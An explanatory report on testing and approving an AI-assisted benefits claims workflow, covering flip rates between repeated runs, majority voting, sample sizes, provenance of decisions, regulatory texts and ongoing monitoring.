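A correction that seems to work on the claims that prompted it may not work on others, and it may not even have worked on the original claims. Suppose the office selects claims on which two runs disagreed, and each of these claims gets its usual decision in 60% of runs. The office then makes a change that has no effect and runs every selected claim twice more. The new runs will disagree on only about 48% of the claims, down from 100%, so the change will seem to have halved the disagreement. The rate drops because the office selected only claims on which the runs had just disagreed.

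To avoid this, the office should run new claims under both the old and the corrected version, and include previously stable claims in case the correction makes their results unstable. It should also compare the decisions with those of senior officers, because a change that causes every claim to be referred would also reduce the flip rate.

The new claims should come from ordinary work. Gheyi and colleagues found that Jev 1.13 missed too many smells at its default threshold of 0.5. They chose lower thresholds using one part of their data and tested them on the rest, and F1 rose from 79.7% to 85.4%. But when they applied a threshold chosen this way to the separate set of 46 files, F1 fell from 76.4% to about 73%. Smells were less common in those files, so the extra false alarms outweighed the extra detections. Testing on held-back data from the original sample had not revealed this problem.

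Palacios and colleagues tested their clearer prompts on the same 100 notes in which they had found the missed categories, so the improvement may be smaller on new notes, particularly at a hospital that uses different abbreviations.

Xu and colleagues give their top grade of evidence only to incidents in which a successful retry or a regression test confirmed the repair. A regression test repeats a known case to check that an old fault has not returned. Of their 19 incidents, 8 earned the top grade. The other 11 had a timestamped record and a diagnosis, but no clean test of the repair. The researchers graded their own system without a second assessor, so the grades are not independent. The rule is still a good one for a claims office, which could add the woman's claim to its regression tests and run it many times whenever the search index changes.

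### When majority voting helps

If repeated runs disagree, the office could run each claim several times and take the most common decision. Suppose each run has a probability p of being right and the runs are independent. With five runs, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five runs are right.

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority of five is right | Flip rate, single runs | Flip rate, majority decisions |
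|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 40% | 32% | 48% | 43% |
| 20% | 6% | 32% | 11% |

Voting makes the most common decision on a claim even more common. It makes decisions more consistent in every row, including those where it makes them less accurate. A manager who tracked only the flip rate would see the same improvement whether the workflow usually gets the claim right or wrong.

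An average accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't mean that voting will raise accuracy to 94%. If the workflow is always right on 80% of the claims and always wrong on the rest, five votes cost five times as much and leave accuracy at 80%.

In the earlier invented test of 100 claims, a single run was right 84.4% of the time and a majority vote of five runs was right 90% of the time. The vote did better because most runs reached the right decision on all 20 split claims. This may not be true of real split cases.

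Gheyi and colleagues ran their decision models three times on 1,710 questions, each about one smell in one file. Jev 1.13 gave the same answer all three times on 1,661 of them, or 97.1%. Its majority vote had an F1 of 79.64%, compared with 79.69% for the first run alone. On the 49 questions where the runs disagreed, the first run was right 25 times and wrong 24 times, so there was almost no tendency toward right or wrong answers for voting to amplify. The other two decision models gave identical answers in all three runs, so voting changed nothing. Repetition roughly tripled the cost or the computing time.

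Subramanian found similar consistency in decision models that suppliers host. He sent 50 requests twice to each of five models, with caching off. Four made the same choice both times on every request, and the fifth did so on 96% of the requests that could be compared. The probabilities behind the choices shifted slightly in four of the five models, so a decision near a threshold could still change. On the full test from which he took the requests, these models chose the better answer only 80% to 85% of the time, and asking them again would mostly have produced the same mistakes.

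These results may not apply to workflows that write text and use tools, where repeated runs often disagree much more. Neither Subramanian nor Gheyi and colleagues repeated their tests of text-writing models.

Different models can also share errors, so taking votes from them may not prevent repeated mistakes. Gheyi and colleagues found that all four models they compared were wrong on 195 of the 1,710 questions. Reporting a smell whenever any model found one gave an F1 of 76.3%, below the 79.7% Jev scored alone, because it added more false alarms than correct detections.

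### Disagreement as a warning of error

The office may do better to treat disagreement between runs as a reason for review. Jev's first answer was wrong on 49% of the questions where its three runs disagreed, compared with 17.6% of those where they agreed. A reviewer with time for only a few dozen questions would do well to start with those where the runs disagreed.

The questions on which Jev's three runs disagreed accounted for only 24 of the first run's 316 errors, or 7.6%. On the other 292, Jev gave the same wrong answer all three times, so those errors would have remained even if a person had corrected every disagreement.

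Editing the input in ways that don't change the correct answer can expose instability that repeating the same input misses. Gheyi and colleagues made such edits to the files, including adding neutral comments and changing the layout. GPT Decisions had given identical scores in all three earlier runs, but it changed 54 of its 1,710 answers after the edits. In one case, adding a comment moved its score from 0.03 to 0.76, so a reviewer who checked only scores near the threshold would have missed that question.

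GPT Decisions had originally been wrong on 30 of the 54 questions (56%), compared with about a quarter of all the questions. These 54 answers were well worth reviewing, but they included only about 7% of its errors. The model processed the edited files about a day after the originals, so an unannounced update could explain some of the changes. The claims office could run a similar check by reordering a claimant's documents and running both versions on the same day.

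A model's low confidence can be another warning. Subramanian took the judgements that two decision models were least confident about and sent them to Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model. On a test of following instructions, sending 17% of the cases was enough to match the 91.7% accuracy of Opus alone. On a test of factual and logical correctness, sending 60% gave 92.3%, below the 94.4% that Opus achieved alone. Before relying on a confidence score, the office would have to measure how well the score identifies errors on the office's own claims.

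The office also needs officers to review a random sample of claims that raised no warning, whichever warning it chooses. In the invented test of 100 claims, the workflow got the same ten wrong in all five runs, so an officer who reviewed only the 20 split claims would have found none of those ten.

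## Judging whether a governed workflow is reliable enough

Suppose the claims office has corrected its workflow, and an assessor, perhaps an internal auditor, must decide whether the office may keep using it. The workflow is governed, meaning it has approved versions, stated rules, named people responsible for it, logs and control of changes. These let the assessor see what the workflow did and who changed it. But the workflow can still give inconsistent or wrong decisions, so the assessor needs evidence about the decisions themselves.

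### What belongs in the file

| Item | What it can show | What would make it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and the changes it covers | What the office promises | Wording such as "the system is reliable", which no result could contradict |
| Tolerated flip rate for each severity of harm | How much disagreement the office accepts | A limit chosen after the test |
| Run records | Which versions, documents and rules led to each decision | Missing versions or missing failed runs |
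| Repeated-run results | How often a second run changes the decision | Stored answers counted as new runs, or hand-picked claims |
| Variance estimates | Which changes are most likely to alter decisions | An analysis with no separate term for the source in question |
| Accuracy against an independent standard | How often the decisions are right | Reviewers who saw the workflow's answer first |
| Results for relevant groups of people | Whether the workflow treats some claimants worse | Groups too small to reveal a problem |
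| Plan for monitoring and re-testing | How the office would notice that its evidence is out of date | No named person, or no figure that triggers action |

The office might state (the wording and limits are invented): "If we process each hardship claim twice within a month using our approved model, workflow and configuration, the two recommendations will differ for fewer than 5% of claims."

The test has to match that wording. Running each case twice in one afternoon would miss any changes the supplier makes later in the month, so the office should make the second run at a random time up to a month after the first. The reliability claim doesn't cover a new model or prompt. It also doesn't cover whether the recommendations are right, so the office needs a separate claim about accuracy.

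### How much disagreement to accept

The limit should depend on what happens to the claimant when a run goes the other way. The office might choose these invented limits:

| Possible harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| A claim moves a few places in the queue | None, but the office reports how often it happens |
| An eligible claimant waits for an officer | 5% of claims |
| A claimant has no food or loses their home while waiting | 1% of claims |
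| A letter reveals a claimant's confidential address to a violent former partner | 0.001% of claims |

A single average across these rows would hide the most serious harm. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset.

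The limits depend on how much harm a wait does, what an officer's time costs and how consistent the officers themselves are, so statistics can't determine them.

### How many claims the test needs

The office runs each test claim twice and checks whether the recommendation flips. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent claims would be 0.99^n, which is just under 5% for 299 claims. An office that sees no flips in about 300 claims can therefore say with 95% confidence that its flip rate is below 1%. If a test finds no flips, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is about 3 divided by the number of claims. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 claims without a flip, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

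Requiring no flips at all is hard on good workflows. A workflow with a true flip rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail the 299-claim test 78% of the time. A larger test can allow a few flips and still support the same statement:

| Flips allowed | Claims needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
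| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |

At the invented price of $0.20 a run used earlier, the smallest test costs about $120 and the largest about $420. The extra $300 or so is worth spending to reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting a workflow that the office has spent months correcting.

The calculation requires independent claims. If a factory closes and 80 of its former workers send in nearly identical claims, those claims provide much less evidence than 80 unrelated ones. Repeated runs of one claim aren't independent either. Suppose the office checks accuracy by running 60 claims five times each, and all 300 recommendations are right. Earlier tests have shown a within-case correlation of 0.8, meaning that if one run of a claim is wrong, the others usually are too. With n claims, K runs of each and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent results that would carry the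 same information is

nK ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ] = 300 ÷ 4.2, or about 71

Seventy-one correct results support an error rate below about 4%, but not below 1%. Rerunning the same 60 claims indefinitely would raise the equivalent number of independent results only to 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy matters for next month's claimants, but rerunning the same 60 claims would barely improve the office's estimate of it.

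### Why the limits come first

The 95% figure applies only if the office fixes its limit before seeing the results. With a fixed limit, fewer than one in twenty workflows with a flip rate of 1% would pass the 300-claim test. That is no longer true if the office adjusts the limit to fit the result. Suppose it sees four flips in 300 claims and then decides that anything below 5% is acceptable. The workflow passes, but it would also have passed with eight flips, and with twelve the office might have chosen a limit of 8%.

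Repeated attempts weaken the test in the same way. If the office tries ten versions of its prompt, each with a true flip rate of exactly 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get through 300 claims without a flip. The file should therefore list every test the office ran, including the failures, and the office should test the winning version again on new claims.

The office also needs to decide in advance what counts as the same decision, how to treat timeouts, which groups to report and when to stop testing. If a limit later proves unreasonable, the office can change it and give its reasons, but it then needs new claims to test against the new limit.

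### An independent standard, and results for groups

For the accuracy test, senior officers should decide each claim before they see the workflow's recommendation. This is the expensive part of the file, because 400 claims at 15 minutes each take 100 hours, and a second officer also needs to decide some of the claims to measure how often officers agree. If two officers agree on only 85% of claims, a workflow that matches one of them on 95% probably reproduces some of that officer's habits.

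The overall flip rate can also be low when the rate for one group is high. Suppose 20 of the 400 test claims come from people who applied through an interpreter. Even if none of the 20 flips, the group's true flip rate could be as high as 14%. To support a limit of 5% for this group, the office needs at least 59 such claims and no flips. It should therefore collect extra claims from small groups and weight the results, as it did for claims near the threshold.

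### A complete record can support a wrong decision

A workflow could score the woman's claim at 45 every time, record each step flawlessly, and still be wrong, since the senior officers gave it 70. A correct decision can also have a bad basis. If the workflow had relied on a leaflet that the office had withdrawn, Monday's approval would still be right, but the office couldn't defend the reasons it gave her.

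In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested whether a decision can be correct without being governed. The paper distinguishes three kinds of provenance, or evidence of where something came from. Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts behind a decision, execution provenance links each completed task to proof that someone or something did it, and change provenance shows which past work a new rule makes out of date.

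In one experiment, a small language model handled five invented business requests, three times each, using 13 invented company records. Some were policies in force, while others were drafts, expired waivers or rules for other situations. The ordinary version retrieved records, chose an action and cited records to justify it. It chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that had no authority over the request. For example, it cited a public branding standard for a harmless change of colour theme. A governed version, which asked the model to judge which records applied before relying on them, also chose the expected action every time and made no unsupported citations. A second governed version, which made this check on every request, cited an irrelevant exception in two runs.

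Another experiment concerned proof of completion. The model planned six tasks for taking on a new supplier and reviewed its plan, which was correct. One task then came back marked complete without the required evidence. The ordinary version accepted this and closed the case in all three runs. The governed version kept the task open until it received valid proof. In the claims office, the equivalent would be a run that reports "income verified" when the log contains no result from the income lookup.

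Salas invented the scenarios and wrote the expected answers himself, and the 15 runs cover only five different scenarios. The governed version in the first experiment also used more model calls (36 against 30), so the extra checking step alone, rather than the permanent record, may explain the improvement. The experiments show that right actions and sound reasons don't always occur together, but not how often one occurs without the other in real offices.

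Salas's most useful result for an assessor is the failure of a rule he wrote for deciding whether a file contained all the required documents. The rule worked perfectly on his own examples. He then tried it on 30 files that separate AI agents had prepared and other AI agents had reviewed. It blocked all 23 incomplete files, but it also blocked all seven complete ones, so it did no better than blocking every file automatically. The software had enforced the rule exactly as written, but the rule was wrong for those files.

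The records may also contain less information than they seem to. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) tested whether simple checks can identify records that are good enough to explain a decision. He built 64 synthetic cases from eight kinds of record, such as reasoning logs and signed ledgers, with one complete and seven damaged versions of each. A sufficient record had to establish, among other things, who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and on what evidence.

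| Check | Cases it passed | Cases it passed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the steps exists | 56 | 48 |
| The record has a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| All four expected kinds of document exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes the full check for its type | 8 | 0 |

When Solozobov removed the policy from the records, the first three checks still passed every case. He also tested a method that judges each property separately. It passed none of the insufficient cases, but only 56% of its judgements of individual properties were correct.

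Solozobov deliberately made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient, so these percentages don't estimate how often real records fall short. With that mix, a check that passed every case would have been wrong on 87.5% of them, and one that rejected every case would never have passed a bad record. The correct answers come from his own rules, with no human review. He states that the benchmark doesn't measure legal adequacy or how common such gaps are.

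The assessor can test the claims office's records by picking 50 decisions at random and trying to reconstruct each one from the log alone. The log should show which policy passages the model received, whether they were in force, who had approved the prompt and how the score became a recommendation.

### What testing can't establish

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't justify confidence in a system whose failures must be extremely rare. If a system runs for n hours without a failure and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about 50–50. Aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in about a billion hours. That is around 115,000 years, and 1,000 copies running at once would still need more than a century to accumulate that many hours.

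Aviation deals with this problem by combining tests with analysis. Engineers examine the design until they have good reason to believe it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical argument that someone who is 95% confident a system has no faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failure, can expect about 10n more hours without failure. A manufacturer can apply this in stages, testing enough to cover the first year, when few copies are in service, and then relying on that year's experience to support the next. Bloomfield and Rushby report Koopman's objection that early users bear more risk. They accept this but consider it ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

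An office can't count on the tenfold gain with a language model, because nobody understands how one works well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can analyse. The claims office needs this approach for the confidential address, because showing by testing that the failure rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 claims without a failure. An ordinary program that stops any letter containing a protected address is short enough to check line by line.

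Testing can, however, comfortably reach the office's limit of 1%, which is looser than the weakest level of assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby name, one failure in a thousand. They set demanding conditions even for modest figures: the test cases must be a random sample of real use, the test environment must match the real one, each result must be judged correctly, and the future must resemble the past. They also say that the number of tests becomes "astronomical" if any test fails, which is too pessimistic at these levels. For a limit of 1%, allowing two flips raises the number of claims from 299 to 628.

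The file then needs an argument that connects the evidence in it. Engineers call this an assurance case, which consists of a main claim, the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each. In the claims office, the statement "fewer than 5% of recommendations flip" depends on the repeated runs and on the smaller claims that the sample was random and that no run reused a stored answer. Listing these claims lets an assessor challenge the weakest one.

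### What official texts require

The main legal and regulatory texts in the European Union and the United States require record-keeping, testing and consistent performance, but they don't set a maximum flip rate.

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used to decide who gets public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance in that respect. Neither article sets a minimum level of accuracy or consistency. A system whose decisions flipped constantly could still meet the logging duty, and its log would be good evidence that it was failing the consistency duty. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but the provider chooses the figures. Technical standards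 may add some detail, and an office in the EU should check those that apply to it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A benefits office would normally fall under the earlier date.

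In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST (2026) describes it as calling for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and for organisations to document how they manage risk. The newer guidance on statistics explains how to report a result but doesn't set a standard for which results are good enough. NIST states that no single formula suits every evaluation, and asks evaluators to disclose their assumptions and which kind of accuracy they mean. The guidance also shows why an accuracy figure alone isn't enough. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments, but they were more consistent across repeated attempts at the table questions.

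Banks have had detailed guidance on statistical models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), acting with the Federal Reserve and a third regulator, replaced it with the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version covers validation, monitoring and control of models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The regulators said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. A bank that processed loan applications with a workflow like the claims office's would therefore find no numerical limit in the guidance and, strictly speaking, no guidance on its language model.

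The Federal Reserve's guidance is still useful because it recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. The claims office could do this by choosing an assessor who didn't build the workflow and has the authority to stop it. The guidance also warns that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it.

### A verdict on the claims workflow

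Suppose the office set its limits in January, tested the corrected workflow in February and gave the assessor these results. The figures are hypothetical. The upper limit is the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Limit | Result | Upper limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, ordinary claims | Below 5% | 11 of 400 (2.8%) | 4.5% | Pass |
| Flips, ordinary claims from self-employed people | Below 5% | 6 of 60 (10%) | 19% | Fail |
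| Flips, claimants without food or facing eviction | Below 1% | 4 of 300 (1.3%) | 3.0% | Fail |
| Wrong recommendations, ordinary claims | Below 10% | 26 of 400 (6.5%) | 8.9% | Pass |
| Decisions citing a policy not in force | None in 50 | 3 of 50 | – | Fail |

The assessor accepts the workflow with three conditions:

1. Claims from people without food or facing eviction go to an officer on the same day. The form already asks about both, so ordinary code can pick these claims out.
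2. Claims from self-employed people also go to an officer. The office can ask for this condition to end once a corrected version has processed at least 124 new claims of this kind with no more than two flips.
3. A program checks every cited policy passage against the list of policies in force and stops the run if one is missing from it.

Accepting the workflow outright would have been wrong, although it passed both tests on ordinary claims as a whole. Self-employed people submitted 60 of the 400 claims, but their claims accounted for six of the 11 flips and, in this example, 12 of the 26 errors. The workflow gave a wrong recommendation on one in five of their claims, compared with about one in 24 of the others.

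The office can recognise both groups of affected claimants before a run begins, so the assessor doesn't reject the workflow. If the errors had been spread across claims with nothing in common, no condition of this kind would have helped. The remaining 340 ordinary claims had five flips, or 1.5%. The true rate may be slightly higher, so the office should check this figure on new claims.

A stricter assessor could reasonably withhold approval until the third condition is in place and working. Three of the 50 decisions rested on policies that no longer applied, and a claimant who appeals is entitled to ask which policy the office used. The assessor should record this disagreement alongside the verdict so that the next assessor knows the decision was close.

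### When the evidence expires

The verdict covers only the versions the office tested. In the office's earlier variance study, workflows contributed more error than models did. That study came before the corrections, so it may be out of date, but it suggests that even a reworded prompt needs a serious test.

| Change | What the office repeats |
|---|---|
| New model version, or control claims whose results have shifted | Every test |
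| New prompt, search index or order of steps | Every test |
| New temperature or reasoning effort | Every test |
| New serving software or hardware | Flip rate, then the other tests if it has risen |
| New approval threshold | No new runs: the office recalculates flips and errors from the saved scores |
| New policy | The officers' independent decisions, then every test |
| A different mix of claimants | Flip rate, accuracy and group results on a new sample |

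Knowing which evidence depends on which version can save work. When Salas changed a privacy rule partway through a job, the governed workflow repeated only the one task that depended on it, while the ordinary workflow repeated all six. Over three runs, that came to three repeated tasks instead of 18, and both workflows ended up equally up to date. The saving depends on a correct list of dependencies, so an office that isn't sure of its list should repeat everything.

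Before a new version goes live, the office can run it alongside the old one on the same stored claims without acting on its results. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend comparing decisions as well as the wording of the rules, by listing the cases that a policy change would newly allow, send for review or deny. For the claims office, the two useful lists are claims that move from "refer" to "approve" and claims that move the other way, since these changes can cancel out in the approval rate. The office should rerun the listed claims under both versions, because some will have changed only through repeat noise.

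Tests before launch aren't enough, because some changes happen without anyone at the office deciding on them. In a March 2026 report on deployed systems, NIST described a growing need to monitor AI in real-world settings. The office could run 100 randomly chosen claims a second time each month and investigate if five or more flip. With a true flip rate of 1.5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 6%, the office would have a 72% chance of noticing in the first month and a 92% chance within two. The plan should name who investigates and who may switch the workflow off in the meantime.
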